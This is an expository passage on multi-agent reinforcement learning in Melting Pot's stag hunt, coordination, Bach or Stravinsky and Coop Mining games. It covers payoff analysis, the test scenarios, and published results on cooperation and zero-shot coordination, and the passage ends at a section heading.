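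The 2021 version was simpler, with only three bot scenarios (one each for stag players, hare players and grim reciprocators) and a test in which copies of one policy fill all eight places. Leibo and colleagues noted that, in this last test, agents inclined towards stag would do better than those inclined towards hare only if they didn't run out of stag. Eight agents willing to cooperate could therefore still fail if some of them picked up more stag than they needed.

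### How people and other learners play stag hunts

People do quite well at a stag hunt with these incentives. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In each experiment, people played a two-by-two stag hunt for several rounds with changing partners and no chance to talk beforehand. Rescaling the payoffs does not change the incentives, so the paper can compare games that used different amounts of money.

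In the games equivalent to Melting Pot's table, about 69% of people chose stag in the first round and 90% in the eighth, when the lowest share in any session was 70%. Far fewer people chose stag when the break-even probability was 80% instead of 50%. In one group of those games, the share fell from 41% in the first round to 13% in the eighth.

Across the data, people chose stag more often when doing so required less confidence in their partner. Risk dominance alone predicted their choices poorly, because some sessions reached 100% stag in games where hare was risk dominant. Choices also depended on the setting, since people in a new experiment with sixteen stag hunts to play at once chose stag less often than people in the earlier experiments when break-even probabilities were in the middle range.

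These figures aren't a target for Melting Pot agents, because the participants made one simple choice per round and knew the payoffs, while the agents have to discover the rules and carry their choice across a map. But the figures suggest that the payoff table itself isn't a serious obstacle, since most people who understand it end up playing stag.

Learning algorithms are less reliable even without a map. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt table, with 2 for hunting together, 1 for playing safe and a varying penalty for hunting alone. Selfish agents often settled on the safe option when the penalty was high. The researchers then made agents prosocial by adding the partner's reward to the agent's own:

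**Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ**

Rᵢ is the agent's reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and α ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that values only its partner's reward. At α = 0.5, the agent values both rewards equally, as in prosocial training with two players. Prosocial pairs hunted together more often, and making just one of the two agents prosocial worked almost as well.

This helps because, with Melting Pot's payoffs, the break-even probability becomes (1 − α)/2, so it drops from 1/2 for a selfish agent to 1/4 for one that values both rewards equally. However, an agent with this lower threshold would also play stag with a partner that hunts only 30% of the time, and average 1.2 per encounter instead of the 2 it would get from hare. During training, its persistence may lead the partner to play stag more often. But most of the bots in a Melting Pot test follow fixed rules and can't be won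 over, so the agent loses reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise advise selfish play if the partner doesn't adapt enough.

One prosocial agent also has less influence in a larger group. In their five-player games, it made a great difference when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the others played only with it, but very little when everyone played with everyone. Arena is closer to the second arrangement.

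The advantage of having one prosocial agent nearly disappeared when Peysakhovich and Lerer moved the game onto a 5 by 5 grid. A stag walked towards the nearest agent, and both agents had to step on it at the same time to earn 5 points each. An agent that stepped on it alone lost points. The agents moved at random at the start of training, so the chased agent usually touched the stag alone and learned to stay away from it. Two prosocial agents did better, though the effect was weaker than in most of the other games. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt because they were unlikely to catch it together by accident.

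*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) kept the rewards of a similar grid game fixed and changed only how predictable the game was. Hunting together gave each agent a reward of 25, gathering a plant gave 2, and touching the stag alone gave −1. The eight versions differed in whether the agents started in fixed or random positions, whether the stag did, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or wandered at random. Agents learned to hunt together at least part of the time in all four versions with a following stag, but in only one of the four with a wandering stag. In the other three, they almost always gathered plants.

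With these payoffs, gathering is not the risk-dominant equilibrium, although Yasir and colleagues describe it as one. By the formula above, hunting has the higher expected reward once the partner's probability of hunting exceeds about 12%. The threshold is still only roughly 10% to 19% when calculated from the rewards that trained hunters and gatherers earned in the three difficult versions. Fear of hunting alone would have to be extreme to explain the result.

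Their other experiments suggest that the agents had trouble discovering the hunt. When one program controlled both agents and tried to maximise their combined reward, it failed in the same three versions, although it had no partner to be unsure of. Longer training and different settings didn't help, but a period of practice in which plants earned nothing and delay carried a penalty did. When the agents returned to the original game, their rewards stayed well above what gathering could provide, which shows that they could hunt once they had learned how.

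Caution can also lead agents to choose hare. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a 9 by 9 stag hunt based on Melting Pot's, with hare near the starting points and stag in the corners. The agents receive 15 numbers instead of an image, which removes most of the perceptual work. The numbers include both players' positions, the distances to the nearest stag and hare, and what each player is carrying. Agents with low aversion to risk came to play stag with each other, and highly risk-averse ones came to play hare. Risk aversion seems to matter less in people. Dal Bó and colleagues found no change in behaviour when they used a lottery method to make participants indifferent to risk.

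### Mistrust or clumsy play?

A low score in Stag Hunt in the matrix could mean that an agent avoids stag because its training partners seldom brought any. It could also mean that the agent can't tell the two colours apart, takes too long to find its partner, or picks up resources it doesn't want. When Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced the mechanism, they likewise distinguished between an agent that chooses the wrong strategy because it misjudges what its opponent is doing and one that chooses the right strategy but carries it out badly.

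A partner can mistake clumsiness for distrust. Players pick up whatever they step on, so an agent might collect five stag but walk over four hare on the way, leaving it with six stag and five hare. If its partner has added only five stag, the agent earns 2.78 instead of the 3.22 it would have earned without picking up the hare. The partner gets only 2.16, about what it would have earned by playing hare itself. A grim reciprocator might count the agent's mixed inventory as hare and stop cooperating, depending on the threshold in its script.

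Speed also affects the score, because the focal per-capita return adds up all the rewards in an episode. If each agent adds five objects before every encounter, a pair that always plays stag but has only 25 encounters finishes with about 81 points each. A faster pair that always plays hare and has 50 encounters finishes with about 90 each, so it outscores the pair that cooperates.

The grid experiments show that agents can fail to hunt for reasons other than caution, but their main difficulty doesn't carry over directly to Melting Pot, where the stag objects stay in place and each player gathers its own. Two untrained agents can discover that joint stag is worthwhile without reaching the same spot at the same moment, since even a slight surplus of stag in both inventories earns them slightly more than 2. It is still hard to read the image, keep the inventory clean and judge a partner that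 is usually out of sight.

Comparing scenarios helps separate these explanations. An agent that does well with hare players but poorly with stag players is playing hare out of habit. One with the opposite pattern has learned to hunt but doesn't notice when its partner won't. An agent that does badly with both is probably struggling with the map or the objects. The agents in the 2021 trials that did well with their training companions but badly with strangers had evidently learned to get around, so they are more likely to have misread unfamiliar partners than to have navigated poorly.

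Researchers can check more directly by recording the inventories at each encounter and the number of encounters per episode. If the agent holds mostly hare when its partner has been bringing stag, that suggests it chose the wrong strategy. An even mixture suggests poor execution, and holding only stag but having few encounters suggests that the agent is slow.

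## Coordination games: finding and following a convention

An agent in a stag hunt may choose hare because it is safer, but Pure Coordination, Rationalizable Coordination, and Bach or Stravinsky have no safe choice. Players who fail to match earn little, whatever they picked, so each has to find out which match the others are aiming for. All three games use the stag hunt's inventory rule, and each has an eight-player Arena form and a two-player Repeated form.

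### Three payoff tables

Pure Coordination has objects of three colours, which Agapiou and colleagues label a, b and c. Matching on any of them pays 1 to both players:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each match is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Nobody prefers one colour to another, so Leibo and colleagues describe the convention that emerges in a group as "entirely arbitrary". The players also look identical, so an agent can't easily remember who tends to choose which colour and has to go by what the group as a whole chooses.

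Players can also earn some reward without coordinating. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) states that in a game like this with n options, a player who picks at random earns 1/n on average, whatever the partner does. In Melting Pot, an agent that carries equal numbers of all three colours earns exactly 1/3 in every encounter.

Rationalizable Coordination has the same structure, but the colours differ in value:

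| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Everyone would now like the group to settle on c, but all three matches are still equilibria. If everybody else gathers a, a player who switches alone to c gets 0 instead of 1.

In Bach or Stravinsky, which older books call Battle of the Sexes, the players disagree about the best match. Half of them, with blue avatars, are Bach fans, and the other half, with orange avatars, are Stravinsky fans. An encounter counts only if it brings together one of each. The Bach fan's payoff comes first:

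| | Stravinsky fan plays Bach | Stravinsky fan plays Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan plays Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach fan plays Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matches are equilibria with a total payoff of 5, so the players disagree only about who gets the larger share. In a third equilibrium, each player picks its own favourite 60% of the time. The two then match in only 48% of encounters and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get by always accepting the other's favourite. If they take turns, they average 2.5 each.

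### When a good agent follows a poor convention

Suppose two players in Rationalizable Coordination each start with one object of every colour and add five of one colour. Each then has six objects of that colour and one of each other colour, or shares of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If both chose a, each earns:

**1 × (3/4 × 3/4) + 2 × (1/8 × 1/8) + 3 × (1/8 × 1/8) ≈ 0.64**

If the partner chose a and the agent insists on c, each earns:

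**1 × (1/8 × 3/4) + 2 × (1/8 × 1/8) + 3 × (3/4 × 1/8) ≈ 0.41**

The full set of rewards, which are the same for both players, is:

| | Partner added five a | Partner added five b | Partner added five c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent added five a** | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| **Agent added five b** | 0.33 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| **Agent added five c** | 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.73 |

When its partner is committed to gathering a, an agent gets a reward of 0.64 if it follows that convention and 0.41 if it doesn't. Following the poor convention therefore raises its reward by more than half, and it can get 1.73 only if the partner changes too. Agapiou and colleagues call a convention of gathering a "deeply irrational" but still test whether agents will join it, which is consistent because a bad convention can be an equilibrium.

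An agent shouldn't follow too readily, though. A partner that has added only one a still holds one c, which is worth three times as much, so the agent does better by gathering c itself. The choices are equally good when the partner has added two a, and following is better only from three onwards. Agapiou and colleagues describe the bots in the relevant Arena scenarios as not collecting their colour too greedily. If that means one or two objects, following the worst convention has no advantage there.

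The agent also needs to be fairly sure which objects its partner has added. If it knows that the partner has added five objects but not whether they are a or c, it should follow only if it is at least 85% sure they are a, because wrongly guessing a loses 1.33, while wrongly guessing c loses only 0.23.

In the Repeated form, the agent can also benefit from finding out whether its partner will change. An agent that insists on c for five encounters loses about 1.2 in total. If the partner then switches to c, the agent gains about 1.1 in every later encounter, so it makes up the loss after two. A typical episode has more than 50 encounters, so a sensible agent would hold out for c briefly, then give in if the partner hasn't switched.

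### What the scenarios test

Each of the three games has fifteen scenarios, many of which test whether an agent can recognise the prevailing convention. In Arena, one focal agent joins seven bots that all gather the same colour, with a separate scenario for each colour. Repeated has the same tests with a single partner, plus one in which the partner's colour varies from episode to episode.

Separate scenarios for each colour help to expose agents that gather the same colour whatever their partners do. In Pure Coordination, with five objects added, an agent that always gathers a earns 0.59 with partners that gather a and 0.20 with the others. Its average over the three colours is 1/3, no better than an agent carrying an even mixture. In Rationalizable Coordination, an agent that always gathers c averages 0.88, compared with 1.19 for one that always matches its partners, so a plain average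 of the rewards would largely hide its failure to adapt.

Other scenarios test whether an agent notices that the convention has changed. Seven bots start with one colour and later switch to another. In Pure Coordination, an agent whose reward drops from 0.59 to 0.20 can infer that its partner has switched, but not to which colour, because both mismatches give the same reward. The agent has to look around or guess. In Rationalizable Coordination, the two mismatches give slightly different rewards, so an agent that has learned to use such small differences can identify the new colour from its reward.

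In one Repeated scenario, the partner matches whatever the agent chose last time. Agapiou and colleagues expect this to be easy, and it is for an agent that stays with one colour. But if the agent also copies its partner's last choice and the two start on different colours, they keep swapping colours and never match, like the tit-for-tat players in the stag hunt.

Copying causes another problem in the Arena scenarios where the focal agents are the majority. Three visitors join them and always choose what their last partner chose. The visitors soon take up the group's colour, which should help the group, but all eight players then want the same objects. Some may run out, especially in the version with greedy visitors, and matching players earn less when they have added fewer objects. In Pure Coordination, two matching players earn 0.59 each if both have added five objects, 0.50 if both have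 added three and 0.38 if both have added one. The focal agents therefore have to keep their convention without taking more than they need.

Bach or Stravinsky has similar tests of stability. In two of them, three bots join the focal agents as Stravinsky fans. Agapiou and colleagues advise the focal agents to stick with whatever convention they have. (They count seven focal agents here, but the game has eight places, so they probably mean five.) The payoffs don't always support this advice. If four of the eight players are Stravinsky fans and three of those are bots, then three of a focal Bach fan's four possible partners are bots. Suppose encounters are random, the focal agents play Bach, the bots play Stravinsky, and everyone adds five objects. The Bach fan then averages 1.02 if it sticks with Bach and 1.30 if it switches to Stravinsky.

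The Repeated form of Bach or Stravinsky tests how an agent deals with stubbornness, which Google DeepMind lists among the social interactions the suite covers. In two scenarios, the partner always plays its own favourite and the agent has to yield. In four others, the agent should stick to its own favourite, because the partner either always plays that favourite (two scenarios) or copies the agent's last choice with occasional errors (two scenarios). With five objects added, an agent earns 2.24 when it gets its way, 1.53 when it yields and 0.61 when neither player yields. It therefore loses 0.92 by holding out once, and if the partner then gives way, it gains 0.71 in each later encounter. Holding out once or twice makes sense, but after ten refusals in a row the agent would have to get its way thirteen times to make up the loss.

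These six scenarios cover both roles, so an agent can't pass them all just by preferring one colour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) makes a similar check on language models by repeating the game with the two players' payoffs swapped. Melting Pot's last two Repeated scenarios lack this balance because the focal agent is a Bach fan in both.

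Those two scenarios test turn-taking, in which the agent has to learn its partner's pattern and predict the next choice. One partner switches between Bach and Stravinsky after every encounter, and the other plays each three times before switching. An agent that follows the switches averages 1.89, while one that always plays Bach averages 1.43. Copying the partner's last choice is the worst possible policy with the simple alternator, because it fails every time and earns 0.61, but it works in two encounters out of three with the slower partner. In Arena, the agent faces the same task with seven bots that play each option twice before changing.

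### Why success in training can predict failure

A group that trains together can reach the highest reward in Pure Coordination with any of the three colours. Once everyone gathers the same colour, an agent learns nothing useful by watching its companions, because their choice never changes. An agent that always gathers that colour earns the same training reward as one that watches its partner and matches its choice. Only a test with an unfamiliar partner that follows a different convention can reveal which behaviour the agent has learned.

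Suppose several groups train separately, and each settles on a colour at random. Within a group, every encounter between players with five added objects yields 0.59. Two agents from different groups match only one time in three and average 0.33. The more firmly a group has settled on a colour, the less its members practise dealing with anything else. In the developers' version 2.0 trials, five agents trained together for each of the two-player colour-matching games. Each agent therefore had several partners, but would experience only one convention if the whole group converged on it.

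The raw results from 2021 for Bach or Stravinsky show how large the gap can be. Agents trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 10.8 per episode with their training companions. One of them earned 8.3 when it joined seven Bach players, but only 1.7 with seven Stravinsky players. The exploiter for the Stravinsky scenario earned 6.5, so a better result was possible. When copies of a single A3C policy filled all eight places, they averaged 10.6. The agents had evidently learned to play the game and had most likely settled on Bach. Agents trained with another algorithm, V-MPO, earned only 7.8 with their training companions, and their scores still fell to about 2 with either group.

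Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with new partners without practising together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argued that agents trained only with themselves develop specialised conventions that fail with others. A common test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes agents that hint "blue" to tell a partner to play its leftmost card. The convention works very well between agents that trained together but makes no sense to anyone else.

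Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. A game has a symmetry if swapping some of its labels leaves it unchanged, as swapping colours does in Pure Coordination. Other-play randomly swaps these labels during training, so an agent can't count on its partner attaching the same meaning to them. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners, and preliminary results with human partners were also better.

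*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the idea with a game in which two players choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one with a different reward, so both can choose it without agreeing beforehand and earn 0.9.

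The same reasoning leads to different opening moves in two Melting Pot games. In Rationalizable Coordination, c stands out and is also the best option, so strangers who reason this way should all choose it first. In Pure Coordination, no colour stands out, so an agent can only guess at first and then adapt.

Zero-shot coordination research usually assumes that both partners want to coordinate and that their developers can agree on a general training method beforehand. No such agreement covers Melting Pot's bots, and some of them collect the worst colour for the whole episode. An agent that always opened with the most sensible choice would still fail with these bots if it never switched. But Melting Pot agents can watch their partners and usually meet them many times, so they have far more information than two strangers choosing among ten levers.

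### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, tested agents with unfamiliar partners in two of the three games. Their method, MRDG, keeps a store of varied partner policies and records of how they behaved. During play, it looks up behaviour similar to the current partner's and uses a second neural network to adjust the agent's policy accordingly. They compared it with three earlier methods, using one scenario per game and four training runs per method:

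| Method | Pure Coordination | Rationalizable Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 0.75 | 2.06 |
| RPM | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| CSP | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ODITS | 0.18 | 0.17 |

RPM, which came second, also saves policies of different skill levels during training and reuses them as partners. This fits the idea that agents need practice with several conventions. Results from the stag hunt game also support the idea, since MRDG's reward fell from 14.6 to 7.9 when Wang and colleagues removed its store of policies. In Pure Coordination, however, MRDG's lead over RPM is small compared with the variation between training runs.

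These numbers are not comparable with the suite's own scores, and they are oddly low. Wang and colleagues report average rewards per episode, but a single match in Pure Coordination gives 0.59 to players with five added objects, so a total of 0.75 would mean little more than one good encounter in an episode of at least 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues also write in one place that the agents train on all six Melting Pot games in the study, and in another that they train on five and meet the sixth only in the test. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the scores.

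Language models might find a convention more easily, since they can read the rules and have learned about human customs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine simple games instead of Melting Pot. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and her partner Bob has to say which it is. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or give up 5 to let Bob see the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

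The light is useful only if both players attach the same meaning to it. If Bob has to guess the meaning, signalling earns zero on average, whereas showing him the animal guarantees 5. Yet pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the light being on should mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog and called this the natural convention. Gemini had noted no inherent reason to prefer either meaning.

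Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal in about 75% of cases without this instruction, but in only about 5% with it. In the remaining cases it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution in the original game. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

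Some models also behaved differently when Hayler and colleagues changed the wording but not the payoffs, either by replacing "light on" and "light off" with red and blue lights or by translating the rules into German. So a shared language gives agents more possible conventions, but it doesn't ensure that they pick the same one.

To fix this, Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short text of general principles for coordination. The models then consistently chose the safe 5 in the cat and dog game, and coordination improved in a range of the other games. The shared text resembles the prior agreement on a training method that zero-shot coordination allows and, like that agreement, helps only if the partner's developers have adopted it too.

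### Is yielding a form of cooperation?

An agent that follows a convention is arguably just adapting to its partner. In most of these scenarios, a completely selfish agent would match its partner too, because it earns more that way. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, it can do well with a turn-taking bot just by learning the bot's rhythm. It also gives up nothing by matching a stubborn partner, since that partner would never have let it have its favourite.

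On the other view, people cooperate when they fit their actions together so that everyone gains, even if nobody sacrifices anything. Yielding to a stubborn partner in Bach or Stravinsky counts as cooperation on this view, because it raises the agent's own reward from 0.61 to 1.53 and its partner's from 0.61 to 2.24. The definition of cooperative intelligence in the 2023 contest doesn't require sacrifice either.

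The scores fit the narrower view better. When the partner copies the agent's last choice, the agent can always insist on its favourite and earn 2.24 per encounter, while the partner earns 1.53. The agent could share the advantage by switching to the partner's favourite for half the episode, but its own average would drop to about 1.89 or slightly less. Agapiou and colleagues advise sticking to the favourite in this scenario, and an agent that does so gets a higher focal per-capita return. The suite's secondary measure, the bots' average return, would at least show how much the partner loses.

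Willingness to follow can also hurt the group. If all eight players in Rationalizable Coordination wait to see what the others collect and then match it, they may end up on the colour worth 1. To avoid this, someone has to start gathering c and accept a few poor encounters before the others join in. Most visitor scenarios can't reward this leadership, because the bots don't change which colour they collect in response to the agent.

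## Coop Mining: safe iron or shared gold

A group stuck on a poor convention needs someone to start a better one. In Coop Mining, someone also has to go first, but the others can see that move before deciding whether to join. Players roam a map and mine ore. Anyone can mine iron alone for a small reward, while gold is worth far more but takes two miners. Players carry no inventory, so a pair can't prepare separately and meet later, as they can in the stag hunt. Both have to be at the same ore at almost the same moment.

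### The rules

Iron and gold ore appear at random in the empty spaces of the map, and players mine them with a beam. Iron is grey and gives a reward of 1 to the player who mines it. Gold is yellow and gives a reward of 8 to each miner, but only if exactly two players hit the same ore within 3 steps. Agapiou and colleagues explain that a gold ore flashes after the first hit to show that it is ready for a second miner. If nobody else joins in time, or if more than one other player does, the ore returns to normal and nobody earns anything.

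The official tests have six players. The map measures 27 by 27 cells, according to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, and its walls block the players' view. Even without walls, a player would see only about a sixth of the map, so players usually can't see most of their possible partners.

Two players who stay together do better mining gold if each gold ore takes them less than eight times as long as each iron ore takes a lone miner. For example, if a lone miner finds iron every 20 steps, the pair comes out ahead if it mines gold more than once every 160 steps. The pair can also mine iron along the way.

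### When is it worth trying for gold?

A player who hits a gold ore first earns 8 if exactly one other player joins and nothing otherwise. Let q be the chance of exactly one helper, and suppose the attempt takes as long as mining k iron ores. Trying for gold then pays if:

**8q > k, or q > k/8**

If a player gives up one iron to try for gold, they need a 12.5% chance of exactly one helper to make the attempt worthwhile. If they give up four, the threshold is 50%, the same as in the stag hunt. If they give up eight or more, gold isn't worth trying for even with a partner who always helps.

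How much iron a player gives up by trying for gold depends mostly on how far it has to walk and how long it waits. Suppose again that it can find iron every 20 steps. If it is already facing a gold ore, firing once takes one step, in which it could have earned a twentieth of an iron, so it should fire if the chance of a helper is above about 0.6%. A detour of 40 steps loses two iron, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 25%. Waiting beside an ore for 100 steps loses five iron, which raises the threshold to 62.5%. So an agent should readily hit any gold it passes but be reluctant to wait for a partner it can't see.

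The second miner takes much less risk than the first. A flashing ore shows that another player has just hit it, so joining is worth 8 unless a third player joins too. Even an agent that expects no help from anyone should therefore join at a flashing ore, and if other players can be relied on to do so, the first miner takes little risk too. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player learns for certain what its partner has brought only after the encounter.

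A player also cannot cheat its partner, because each miner gets its own reward of 8 and neither can take the other's share. The only temptation is indirect, since players who focus on gold leave more iron for everyone else. Guo and colleagues observed this in their version of the game, where a defector could profit from iron that cooperators left.

Agapiou and colleagues compare iron to hare and gold to stag, and the comparison holds for the opportunity cost. But a partner can be hard to find even when the threshold is low. In some versions of the grid game that Yasir and colleagues studied, which had about the same threshold, agents failed to discover the joint hunt. In Coop Mining, two players have to find each other, head for the same ore, fire within 3 steps of each other, and then stay together for the next one.

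### Too many helpers

The stag hunt has no equivalent of a third hunter who ruins the hunt by turning up. In Coop Mining, a third miner does exactly that. Suppose one player hits a gold ore and each of the five others joins independently with probability p. The chance that exactly one joins is:

**q = 5p(1 − p)⁴**

Any of the five could be the helper, who joins with probability p, and the other four must all stay away, which has probability (1 − p)⁴. The results for several values of p are:

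| Chance that each other player joins | Nobody joins | Exactly one joins | Too many join | First miner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 20% | 2% | 1.63 |
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 26% | 3.28 |
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 81% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0.2% | 3% | 97% | 0.23 |

The chance of exactly one helper peaks at about 41% when p is 20%, so one of the five joins on average. If trying for gold means giving up one iron, it is better on average only when p is between about 3% and 53%, because too few players help below that range and too many help above it.

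Crowding can cancel the whole benefit of the gold. In a hypothetical case, six identical players each choose between the same gold ore and an iron ore of their own, without seeing what the others choose. If each chooses gold 20% of the time, gold earns more than three times as much as iron, so any player does better by choosing it more often. This stays true until all of them choose gold about 53% of the time. Gold then earns 1 on average, the same as iron, so the players are no better off than if there were no gold.

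If two of the six players mine gold and four mine iron, the group earns 20 in total, instead of the 6 it earns when everyone mines iron. This is a Nash equilibrium, since a gold miner who switched to iron would get 1 instead of 8, and an iron miner who joined the gold miners would spoil the gold and get 0 instead of 1. However, any of fifteen pairs could mine the gold, and every player would rather be in the pair that does. The players therefore have a coordination problem with unequal shares, similar to Bach or Stravinsky. All six mining iron is also an equilibrium, because a player who tries for gold alone gets nothing.

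The calculation exaggerates the problem in the actual game, because players are scattered over the map and can look before they fire. If only one other player is near the ore, crowding is impossible. If two are near, the chance of exactly one helper is 2p(1 − p), which can reach 50%. Six players avoid the problem best by splitting into three pairs that stay apart. An agent that comes across two others at a gold ore should leave it to them, because firing would earn it nothing and could deprive them of 16 points in total.

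### What the six scenarios test

The bots in the scenarios are learning agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained with incentives to extract only gold, only iron, or both. Unlike some stag hunt bots, they don't reciprocate or change type halfway through, so a focal agent only has to find out who mines what and act accordingly, without needing to punish or forgive.

To compare the scenarios, suppose a lone miner can collect 40 iron ores in an episode, while a pair working together can mine 10 gold ores, which gives each of them 80 points. This example leaves out competition for ore and any iron the pair collects on the way.

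In the first scenario, one focal agent joins five bots that mine gold. It should find a partner to mine gold with, and take iron when some is close by. If four of the bots pair up, the fifth has no partner, and the focal agent can complete the third pair. An agent that earns only about 40 here has either not learned to mine gold or not found anyone to mine it with. An agent that keeps joining existing pairs could score even lower, and would also lower the bots' scores.

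The second scenario has five bots that mine both ores. A good agent mines iron alone and joins in whenever there is gold to share. It shouldn't follow a single bot too closely, because that bot may spend much of its time on iron. A low score could mean that the agent misses chances to share gold or gives up too much iron waiting for them.

In the third scenario, all five bots mine only iron. Agapiou and colleagues advise the agent to mine iron away from the others, since none of them will help it mine gold. An agent that learned to cooperate in training and can't stop may earn almost nothing if it waits beside gold ores for most of the episode.

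In two scenarios, five focal agents play with one bot. If the bot mines gold, four focal agents can form two pairs and the fifth can work with the bot, so all five earn 80. If the bot mines iron, the fifth focal agent has no partner and the average drops to 72. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the focal agents take turns in this case. Taking turns would be fairer but wouldn't raise the average, and a fifth agent that kept trying to join a pair would lower it.

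These two scenarios are a weak test of how agents treat strangers. If the five focal agents form two pairs and ignore the bot, they average 72 in both scenarios. If all five mine iron, they average 40, and if one of them instead teams up with the gold-mining bot, the average rises only to 48. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the agents learned to cooperate with their training companions.

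The last scenario is the hardest test of adaptation. One focal agent plays with four iron miners and one gold miner. It can identify the gold miner by watching for a player who tries to mine gold and fails, and should then stay close to that player. With the numbers above, the agent can spend half the episode searching, without mining anything, and still earn as much as it would from mining iron throughout. In practice it can mine iron while it searches, so it should lose less reward than if it only searched.

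The three scenarios whose bots don't switch between ores are more informative together than separately. An agent that always mines iron earns about 40 with five gold miners, with five iron miners and in the search scenario. One that always goes for gold does well with the gold miners and badly with the iron miners. Only an agent that tells its partners apart can do well in all three. The comparison between stag and hare partners is similar, but here an agent that fails to find the right partner can look just like one that prefers iron.

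### Results from trained agents

Agapiou and colleagues published learning curves for their agents, but a curve of total reward can't show how the agents earned it. An agent with 80 points may have mined 80 iron ores alone or 10 gold ores with a partner.

Researchers then tested new learning methods on several games, including Coop Mining. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used it alongside Stag Hunt and Rationalizable Coordination. Agents that share selected experiences during training could do better in such a game, since the whole group could learn what gold is worth from one lucky success at mining it.

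In *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024), each agent learned a world model, a simulation of the game in which it could practise, and nearby agents exchanged information through a neural network. Toledo and Prorok compared CoDreamer with a version that had world models but no communication, and with IPPO, in which agents learn separately by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained the agents on Coop Mining, with four players instead of six, and on three other Melting Pot games. Across the four games, CoDreamer scored best and the version without communication came second. No IPPO run scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

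The agents trained for only 500,000 steps, compared with a billion in the developers' own trials, so the result is mainly about fast learning. Toledo and Prorok left out the official test scenarios because they wanted to study cooperation within a group, not with strangers. They gave every agent the same reward, the sum of what all the agents earned.

That shared reward removes the doubt an agent would have under individual rewards about whether its partner would rather mine iron. Every agent gets 16 for a gold ore and 1 for an iron ore, whoever mines it, so they all want the same thing. An agent left out of a pair loses nothing. The break-even chance of a helper also falls from k/8 to k/16, since the agent counts its partner's 8 as well as its own. The agent may still be unsure whether its partner has seen the ore or can reach it in time.

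For the same reason, selfishness can't explain IPPO's low scores. Its agents had every incentive to mine gold together but evidently hadn't learned the game well enough. Toledo and Prorok attribute this to the difficulty of learning useful visual features and high-level strategies from so little experience.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* reports the most direct recent test with unfamiliar partners. It used a two-player version of the game with three types of official bot, which mine gold, iron or both. The paper's method, PIP, learns to predict where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. The paper compares PIP with GAMMA and GOAT, two earlier methods that also train agents with artificially generated partners. Over 100 episodes with each bot, PIP averaged 213.5 points, GAMMA 171.3 and GOAT 153.1.

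PIP's lead of 42 points over GAMMA is more than three times its standard error, so chance differences between episodes are unlikely to explain it. But the scores combine all three bots, and the lead could come from about five more gold ores or 42 more iron ores per episode. A score for each bot would be more informative. For instance, players can't mine gold with the iron-mining bot, so any lead there would have to come from mining iron faster.

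The two-player version is also easier in that nobody can spoil the gold by joining as a third miner and the agent doesn't have to choose a partner, but harder in that an agent whose only partner is out of sight can't look for a different one. The agents trained on a map only about a third the size of the full one, so a partner was never far away. Agents that practised on the full map might have learned to search better.

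PIP's predictions seem to help with hidden partners. In a cooking game, when the researchers disabled the predictions in a trained agent, its performance fell furthest with the partners that were in view least often. If the same holds in Coop Mining, part of the difficulty is keeping track of the partner, and an agent that tries to mine gold may still not be there when the ore flashes.

### Unwilling, badly timed or inexperienced?

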